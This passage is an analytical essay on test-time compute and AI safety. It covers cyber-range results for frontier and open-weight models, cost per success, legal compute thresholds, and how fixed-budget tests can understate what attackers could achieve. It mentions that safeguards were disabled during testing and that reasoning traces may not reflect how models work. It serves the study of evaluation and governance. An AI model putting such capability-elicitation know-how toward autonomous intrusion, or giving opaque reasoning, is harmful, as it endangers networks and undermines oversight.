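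On the industrial system, even the most recent of the seven models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps out of seven. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a later version of Mythos Preview was the first model to finish Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial range, and did so in three of ten runs. It also finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs, twice as often as the earlier version, while GPT-5.5 finished it in three of ten.

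AISI thinks results on its ranges would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models. A model's failure to finish a range within that limit is therefore weak evidence that it could not finish with more tokens.

### What long runs cost

Until late 2025, security testers had some reason to keep budgets small. Models lost track of what they had done, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly, so longer runs cost more without helping much. In March 2026, AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security abilities, reported that this had changed.

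*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by AISI, describes tests in which AISI and Irregular each ran models released before and during November 2025 on some of their own private security tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both groups of models improved with the larger budgets, but the newer models improved more and made productive use of 10 to 50 times the budgets testers typically allowed. The finding that 8% of AISI's tasks needed more than 10 million tokens comes from this work.

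These were separate tasks rather than attacks on whole networks, but keeping track and recovering from failure matter even more when tasks are chained together. AISI couldn't measure exactly how much of the gain came from the models rather than the harness. It also notes that, based on METR's results, the pattern may not hold for all software engineering.

A single long run costs too little to deter a serious attacker. At the limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular paid less than $1 for its easier challenges, up to $20 for most of the others and nearly $100 for a few of the hardest. A 100-million-token run on a range cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

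The cost grows because the success rate again rises only with the logarithm of the token budget. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million.

Irregular therefore proposes measuring cost per success, which tends to fall and then rise as the budget grows. Suppose we make 20 attempts with a cap of $2 each, and one succeeds after we spend $40 in total. With a cap of $10, eight succeed for a total of $160, or $20 per success. With a cap of $50, nine succeed, but the other 11 each spend the full $50 and fail, so the total is about $620, or $69 per success. A tester who wants to know the most a model can do should still use the $50 cap, but an attacker with a limited budget would do better with many $10 attempts.

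### Zero Energy

By late 2026 The Last Ones was too easy for the best models. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped to build it and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The Last Ones is weakly defended and contains a planted route for the attacker, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no planted route, so nobody could be sure beforehand that an attack could succeed.

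AISI tested three OpenAI models, and two of them solved the range the first time AISI used it.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time to solve | Median cost to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | None | – | – |

A twelfth GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, the figure in most headlines. A typical run took three times as long.

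Both Astra models succeeded every time and cost roughly $10 an hour, but the newer one cost less in total because it finished sooner. A user who can wait two days and pay an extra $261 gets the same result from the older one.

GPT-5.6-sol is harder to judge. OpenAI released it in July, about two months before announcing GPT-6 Astra. It was competitive with Mythos Preview at building exploits but had no successes on Zero Energy. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI notes that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. The costs in the table come from successful Astra runs, so they don't show how much GPT-5.6-sol would need.

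A model that fails every run in a test may also still have a modest chance of success per run. A model that succeeds in 10% of its runs will fail 12 times in a row 28% of the time, and it has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 runs.

Irregular's tests of the same two generations suggest a large but less absolute improvement. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate on CyScenarioBench, which tests complete attack workflows, rose from 27% for GPT-5.6-sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. If every scenario were equally hard, the older model would have a 61% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, slightly better than the newer model's chance in a single attempt. The scenarios surely differ in difficulty, so extra attempts would help less.

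On FrontierCyber, where models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware, the gap varied with difficulty.

| FrontierCyber difficulty | GPT-5.6-sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6-sol did no worse on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, which suggests that Irregular's labels don't match how difficult the challenges are for this model. Neither generation solved any challenges at the top level.

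There are better reasons to doubt that a larger budget would have been enough on Zero Energy. In *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular found that the model had clear limitations against hardened targets and got worse when a task required consistent reasoning over a long period. Zero Energy is a hardened target that took GPT-6 Astra almost two days, and a model that gets worse during long runs will gain little from an even longer one.

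The Astra models also differed in treating the range as an open research problem. They formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its ranges. If GPT-5.6-sol mainly applies known techniques, extra tokens would let it apply more of them, but that may not be enough on a network where nobody planted a weakness.

Zero Energy is therefore good evidence of a gap between generations, and the most likely explanation is that the newer models can do something the older one does badly or not at all. It is weaker evidence that no amount of compute could close the gap, and it provides little evidence about how cheap and expensive models of the same age compare. OpenAI now sells a cheaper GPT-6.2 model, also called Sol, and running it on Zero Energy would test capability tiers much more directly.

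### No defenders, no safeguards and a head start

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not get this performance. OpenAI told The Guardian that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that GPT-6.2 Astra launched with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for anyone wanting broader access.

A configuration mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had planned. They had no login credentials, but Thesis9 reports that they were in effect starting from a foothold inside the network. AISI will run separate tests from outside and inside the network on the next version of the range. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in but less to search.

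For test-time compute, the most important condition is that no security team was watching. Zero Energy had automated controls, but nobody to investigate an alert and shut the intruder out. A failed run on a range without defenders costs only money, but on a real network it may also warn the defenders.

Suppose each run by a weak model has a 10% chance of succeeding and a 20% chance of being caught by defenders, which ends the campaign. Without defenders, 20 runs would give the model an 88% chance of at least one success. With them, its chance can never exceed 10/(10 + 20), or 33%, however many runs it makes. Defenders reduce the chance of success much less for a strong model that usually succeeds on its first run. Ranges without defenders therefore probably exaggerate how far a weak model could catch up by trying repeatedly.

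### Open-weight models: fewer months behind

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release or monitor every copy, so defenders want to know how long they have before such models can do what the best closed ones do today. In July 2026, AISI estimated this lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

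AISI compared models on 70 separate security tasks, with five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It also compared them on its ranges, with up to 100 million tokens per run.

| Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results on separate tasks | Comparison on The Last Ones | Cost of a 100-million-token run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Level with Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older | $46 |
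| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older | $1.19 |

The open and closed models had the same token limits, so longer runs can't explain these matches. AISI also repeated the comparison on its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed models. The shorter lag must come largely from better open-weight models. Longer runs contribute too, but partly because developers have trained newer models to use them. An open-weight model from early 2025 would probably have stalled long before 100 million tokens.

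On easier tasks, a buyer who can wait five months for a cheaper model gets equally reliable results for far less money. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about a forty-fifth as much.

On The Last Ones, a long simulated attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, while Opus went on to average 16 steps. A GLM-5.2 run cost about half as much as an Opus run, but a second run would not help if it stalled at the same step. One Opus run cost as much as 71 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro, but AISI made only ten DeepSeek runs. AISI also did not tune its set-up for the open-weight models, and thinks its results slightly underestimate them.

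A lag in months can also shrink while the gap in ability grows, if the leading models are improving faster. AISI earlier estimated that the length of security task a frontier model could handle doubled every 4.7 months. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports a newer estimate of the doubling time, 67 to 91 days, at the same limit of 2.5 million tokens. A lag of 6 to 10 months at the old rate meant that the best closed models could handle tasks 2.4 to 4.4 times as long as the best open ones could, while a lag of 4 to 7 months at the new rate means 2.5 to 9 times as long.

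With 50 million tokens, the doubling time falls to between 40 and 50 days, and the same lag corresponds to a factor of roughly 5 to 40. These figures are rough and assume steady trends, but they provide no evidence that open-weight models were closing the capability gap.

AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.3, the latest open-weight leader, has since caught up with GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym. But Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 at 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier on an Epoch AI index of security ability. Epoch AI and AISI use different methods, so this doesn't mean that the lag has grown again, but Barry's figure is no shorter than the upper end of AISI's range.

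## What budget-dependent ability does to safety thresholds

A developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities has to stop at some compute budget. On many tasks the model would do better with a larger budget, and someone outside the company may be willing to pay for one. A model that the developer judged to be below a safety threshold could then exceed it in use.

A rising success curve is not enough to make this happen. Let *S*(*b*) be the model's score with budget *b*, and *T* the score at which it becomes dangerous. The developer wrongly clears the model only if:

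*S*(tester's budget) < *T* ≤ *S*(user's budget)

Suppose a model scores 30% when the tester spends $100, and gains 8 points with every tenfold increase in spending. With $10 million it would score 70%. If the danger threshold is 60%, a developer who judged the model safe from the $100 test would be wrong. That judgment would be correct if the gains stopped after two tenfold increases, because the score would never pass 46%.

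Laws based on training compute have a simpler version of this problem, because they apply without any test of what the model can do.

### Lines drawn in training compute

Training compute is attractive as a legal threshold because developers can estimate it before a model exists, and because a single cutoff separates a handful of very large models from all the others.

| Rule | Training compute | Effect above the line |
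|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk, with extra duties |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Transparency duties, if the developer's revenue is also high enough |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Duty to report to the government |
| MIRI's proposed agreement | 10²⁴ FLOP | Training prohibited |

The last row comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely.

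In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. He suggests that with 10,000 times as much inference compute, it might perform like a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. His rule of thumb is that ten times as much inference is equivalent to 0.7 orders of magnitude more pre-training compute, so 10,000 times as much is equivalent to 2.8, close to the three in his example. By the same rule, the model would need only about 27 times as much inference to match one trained at the EU's threshold. Ord expected people to scale up inference this way at first for a few important tasks, perhaps by as much as 100,000 times.

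Adding inference to the legal total would be complicated because inference compute, unlike training compute, depends on how each person uses the model. Ord instead suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to benefit from long inference. Because so many models now reason at length, the lower threshold could easily become the main one.

In February 2025, Ord wrote of inference scaling "breaking" the strategy of compute thresholds, but in October his *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) described it only as complicating that strategy. He reasoned that heavily trained models benefit from inference too, so the most capable ones will probably still be above the threshold. Extra inference also often stops helping after a few orders of magnitude.

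Ruiloba Portilla, who did his analysis on a MIRI fellowship, also concludes that the thresholds are weaker but still useful. His exchange rate is consistent with Ord's example, since using 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference to save one of training is about the reciprocal of Ord's 0.7. The plateaus do count against Ord, because extra inference may stop helping a model long before it reaches 10,000 times the normal amount.

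Even that evidence is incomplete, because Ruiloba Portilla's data cover single benchmark runs and leave out repeated attempts with a filter. Villalobos and Atkinson's estimates suggest that, when checking answers takes little compute, repeated attempts could make up for a thousandfold cut in training compute. But this would take a million times more inference, not the 10,000 times in Ord's example. His example is therefore most plausible for tasks with a reliable automatic check, and even there it may understate the inference needed by a factor of 100.

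Both defences of the thresholds depend on heavily trained models staying ahead. That is enough for a threshold meant to find the strongest models, but not for one meant to find every model above a fixed level of danger, because a model can cross that level while remaining far behind the strongest ones. This problem especially affects MIRI's threshold, which is meant to keep dangerous models from existing at all.

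### The "inference gap" and its main example

*The Inference Gap* (Caparelli Piochi, 2026) goes further than Ord and argues that new ways of deploying models have made training-centred governance obsolete. The paper describes three gaps. Developers can combine a training run below the legal threshold with long inference and reach frontier ability without closer scrutiny ("threshold decoupling"). Tests at a fixed budget poorly reflect what a model can do when people later run it at a higher budget ("evaluation staleness"). Auditors often can't see a closed model's reasoning, or can't trust that the visible reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer ("reasoning opacity").

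The main example of threshold decoupling is DeepSeek-R1, which matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 after training with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a third of the EU's threshold. This is good evidence that training compute is an unreliable proxy for ability, but it does little to show that inference is the reason, because o1 is also a reasoning model that uses extra compute at inference. Better training methods could explain R1's result equally well, and in that case adding inference to the legal total would not have fixed the problem.

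Caparelli Piochi also argues that agents widen all three gaps, since one task can involve hundreds of model calls, and that their combined inference can far exceed the compute used in training. The claim about compute may well be true for all of a model's users together, but a single task uses far less compute than training. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as running the model, so a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would have to process about 6 trillion to match its training compute. That is 60,000 times as many as in AISI's longest runs on The Last Ones.

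The proposed reforms are modest and need no research breakthrough. Providers would declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for one call, run their dangerous-capability tests at that maximum, and keep full records of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses. But this limit doesn't cap the number of calls, so a test at the declared maximum could use far less compute than an agent working for days. Caparelli Piochi accepts that the declaration works only where the provider controls the hardware. Developers of open-weight models could at most publish a figure in the model's documentation, which would not bind anyone who downloads the model.

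The reforms also don't cover distillation, which can give a small model some of a stronger model's ability without extra inference afterwards. Ruiloba Portilla considers a related method the harder problem for training thresholds: a developer could use long inference to produce good training data, train a new model of similar size on it, and repeat. Ord points out that the EU would count this inference as training compute, but the duties apply only once the company puts the model on the EU market. Until then, outsiders might not know how capable the company's best model had become.

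The AI Act has some flexibility. According to Ord, its code of practice for the most advanced models requires developers to account for inference compute. Article 51 also lets the EU's AI Office classify a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities. For a model below 10²⁵ FLOP, Article 51 matters more, but someone would first have to notice that the model was dangerous. Ord notes that California's law does not allow a switch to capability-based thresholds.

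### Testing at one budget, use at another

Developers' own capability thresholds depend on what a model can do, regardless of how it was trained. This avoids the weakness of the legal thresholds, but whether a model is judged to have crossed a threshold then depends on the test.

Testers have failed to elicit a model's best performance before. In an October 2024 review, included in the change log for its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the risk of a large underestimate was low. Those omissions cost little to correct, unlike a budget that is too small by a factor of a thousand.

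The evidence that ability grows with budget is strongest in security. AISI found that no model could finish The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. It roughly estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. Many capability thresholds describe long projects, such as replacing a research team or breaking into a hardened network, so a fixed token limit will stop agents before they finish the tasks that safety testers most need to see.

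AISI has shown this pattern only for security and software engineering, and biology may be different. A model advising on laboratory work gets no feedback on its advice until someone tries it. HealthBench's medical questions are a poor stand-in for weapons development, but the flat results on them are a reason not to assume that every dangerous ability rises with compute as steeply as hacking does.

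It is easier to show that others can outspend the testers. In the lecture slides *RL for LLMs*, Brown (2026) notes that developers typically run safety tests for less than $100, while a dedicated state could easily spend $10 million on inference, a difference of five orders of magnitude. Even AISI's 100-million-token runs on The Last Ones can cost no more than $100.

Brown's comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. A state's $10 million would have to pay for a whole campaign, and might buy 100,000 runs at $100 each instead of one enormous run. How much the extra runs helped would depend on whether the attackers could tell which ones had succeeded. In security they often could, because they can run an exploit to see whether it works.

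### Diminishing returns, cost and safety margins

Extra compute brings diminishing returns, but the model in the invented example above still goes from 30% to 70%. A plateau below the danger point would protect the public, but a tester can demonstrate a plateau only by using more compute than it takes to reach it. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the range of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing.

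Cost is a stronger barrier, but it doesn't stop everyone. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one threshold for chemical and biological weapons concerns people with basic technical training. A higher one concerns well-resourced teams, such as a programme with millions of dollars and staff with recent doctorates. A test for the lower threshold can reasonably limit spending to what an individual could afford, but a $100 test for the higher threshold would use a tiny fraction of what such a team could spend.

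Anthropic also includes cost in its threshold for automated AI research. Its models can cross it by replacing all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. A model that could do the work at 20 times the cost of the staff would not meet this condition. If its running cost then fell by three-quarters, it would cross the threshold without any new ability.

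Costs can fall that far quickly. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of benchmarks falls about 73-fold per year, or 27-fold if an outlier is excluded. Both figures track the cheapest model available at each date, so the cost of running any one model probably falls more slowly. But whether the cheaper model is old or new hardly matters to a government worried about who can do something dangerous.

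A developer can also leave a margin below the threshold. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "alert thresholds" meant to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or move the alert threshold. Anthropic's original policy had a sixfold "scaling buffer". If we read this as six times the training compute, it is equivalent to roughly 8 to 12 times more inference at the exchange rates from Ruiloba Portilla's data. That would cover only about one of the five orders of magnitude between Brown's two figures.

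Anthropic could not rely on the margin either. In the 2024 review, it reported that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that available techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence. It had used observations and rough predictions instead. A margin helps with small test errors, but the developer has to know roughly how large the errors could be before choosing it.

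### What three leading developers have written

The last reply is that thresholds should describe harm instead of scores. Developers already do this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds thresholds based on severe risk in 12 companies' policies. OpenAI, for example, treats a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help. That description includes no budget, so a model that could do this for $10 million would presumably qualify, even if it failed every test costing $100.

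In principle, extra compute can't push a model over such a threshold, because a model that needs only more compute was over it from the start. But the developer still has to decide how much compute to use before concluding that a model is below the threshold, and the three companies give different amounts of guidance on that.

Google DeepMind is the most explicit. In version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, the company says it will seek "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" in its tests, so that they also cover the systems people are likely to build with the model. It concedes that outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out a dangerous ability than its own testers do, except in AI research, where it doesn't expect other groups to work much harder than it does. The appropriate amount of inference compute depends on the threat, and the company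 gives no figure.

Google DeepMind's rules for retesting are less suited to the problem. After a model's first release, a new full assessment depends on whether the company has substantially modified the model. If users find ways to spend a hundred times more on each task with the same model, that rule alone would not require a new test. The company also monitors its models after release, so it could still notice the change.

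OpenAI comes close to stating the argument's main premise. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes a passage in which OpenAI regards any one-time effort to draw out a frontier model's capabilities as a lower bound. The post adds that the framework does not discuss the details of OpenAI's capability tests. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under the EU's AI Act, uses legal compute thresholds, but the Preparedness Framework does not depend on them.

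OpenAI's practice with GPT-6 Astra suggests a sensible way to handle tests that give only a lower bound on a model's ability. Before releasing the model, the company announced that preliminary results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. Under such a rule, the developer must show that a model is below the threshold. It hasn't done so if the success curve is still rising when the test ends and a plausible budget could bring the model to the threshold.

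The thresholds and reporting rules in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force from July 2026, do not mention test-time compute. They do require the company to publish its evidence about dangerous abilities in a risk report every three to six months, and results at several compute budgets would fit naturally there. AISI writes that leading providers, which it does not name, are now helping to improve how the field evaluates and reports agents' abilities.

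### Projecting to an attacker's budget

In his lecture slides, Brown proposes replacing single scores with curves and having safety testers project performance at budgets beyond those they can try. Testers could then estimate what an attacker could do with $10 million without spending that much themselves.

A few cheap measurements are consistent with very different scores at larger budgets. Suppose a model scores 10% with $1, 20% with $10 and 30% with $100. If each tenfold increase in spending keeps adding 10 points, the model will score 80% with $10 million. If it levels off after one more tenfold increase, it will stay at 40%. A projection for $10 million should therefore give the whole range from 40% to 80%, and a danger point of 60% would fall in the middle of it. The developer could then pay for a $1,000 or $10,000 test to narrow the range, or apply the stronger safeguards without waiting.

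Very long runs also take time that more money cannot reduce. Brown imagines a model that works for months and asks how anyone could know what it will be doing after the first month. The only certain way to find out is to run it for a month. A long enough test of a leading model might end after a competitor had released a better one. AISI still considers it an open question whether the results of cheap runs can be used to predict those of expensive ones.

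Compute is also only one of the things that users can add to a model. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, groups these additions as "non-model gains". An inference gain comes from more compute, a systems gain from better tools or a better harness, and an asset gain from something the developer doesn't have, such as classified data. A government might combine all three by giving a model secret data, a specialised harness and a very large compute budget, and the developer could not reproduce any of these before release.

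Goemans and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2 as evidence that inference can close gaps between models. It beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times more tokens. Since such a small increase was enough, the two models were already close on those tasks, and the result is weak evidence about whether a much weaker model could catch up.

Their proposal for testing is more useful. Since nobody can find the limit of a model's ability, developers should ask what an actor with given resources could get out of it in a given time. The test result then depends on the actor's resources and time. A model might be safe against an individual with $1,000 and a week, but not against a state with $10 million and a year. The developer could then match its safeguards to the actors it is worried about. It would also have to repeat the assessment after release, when somebody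 publishes a better harness or prices fall.

Goemans and colleagues also consider measures outside the model, such as having cloud companies look for unusual surges in inference compute. They acknowledge that checking what customers use the compute for would raise serious privacy problems, and that misuse might not need enough compute to stand out. AISLE's scan of the whole FreeBSD kernel cost less than $100, and no cloud provider would notice a bill of that size.

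The main objection to their view is that the underlying model still limits what any amount of compute or software can achieve. Most of the impressive systems they cite used models at or near the frontier. They answer that more people become able to do something dangerous as ordinary models improve, even if the best results still require the best model. The exploit results partly support both sides. No older model is known to have matched Mythos Preview by running longer, but an open-weight model can now build working exploits for Firefox.

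### How much time restricted access buys

If cheaper models eventually reach the same results, restricting a strong model only delays wider access. Mythos Preview was about two months ahead of the next closed model at building exploits, and AISI estimates the wait for open-weight models at 4 to 7 months.

Brown argues that such a period is valuable because expensive computation gives an early view of what will soon be cheap. He suggests that an ability that costs $1 million to use today might cost $100 next year, and that developers and governments can use the time in between to prepare. Ruiloba Portilla's data imply a slower fall. At 73-fold per year, $1 million would become about $14,000 after one year and would take a little over two years to reach $100. If the slower rate is right, there is more time to prepare than Brown's example suggests.

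Ord makes a similar point about the first AI systems that can do a human's job. If they need a hundred times more inference, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies, and each copy may cost more than the worker it could replace. Researchers could then study these systems and show them to political leaders before the systems transformed the economy.

In computer security, even a two-month head start can have a lasting benefit, because later attackers can't exploit a flaw that defenders have already fixed. Project Glasswing gave the selected organisations a chance to find and fix flaws before comparable models were widely available. The rise in newly recorded serious flaws that spring is some evidence that defenders used it.

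The time may be too short because much has to happen after someone finds a flaw. Suppose half of the remaining vulnerable computers are repaired each month. After two months a quarter are still exposed, and another four months would reduce that to less than 2%. Many industrial systems and old devices are repaired far more slowly. A published repair can also show attackers where the flaw was. Organisations outside the restricted programme have to wait for others to do the work, and some of these organisations will be the easiest targets.

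Other defences take longer still. Goemans and colleagues recommend making society more resilient, for example by having suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders. A two-month delay is little use to a government that needs years to pass a rule, build the screening and check that it works, unless the early demonstration persuades the government to start sooner.

A single company also has limited control over the delay. Anthropic promises to hold back highly capable models when it is clearly in the lead and lacks a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. That promise lasts only until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Google DeepMind warns that some safeguards lose much of their social value if other developers don't adopt them. Restricting access therefore helps most when the work done during the delay can be finished quickly, as some software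 repairs can, and when the next developer to reach the same level also restricts access.

The companies' own reasoning can justify ending the delay. Google DeepMind considers the added risk of releasing its own model low if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. Anthropic requires explicit approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust when such an argument plays a major part in a decision. The argument is sound only if the other models can be used to do the same harm at a similar cost. If they need a thousand times more compute, releasing the stronger model would still let many people obtain a dangerous result they could not have afforded before.
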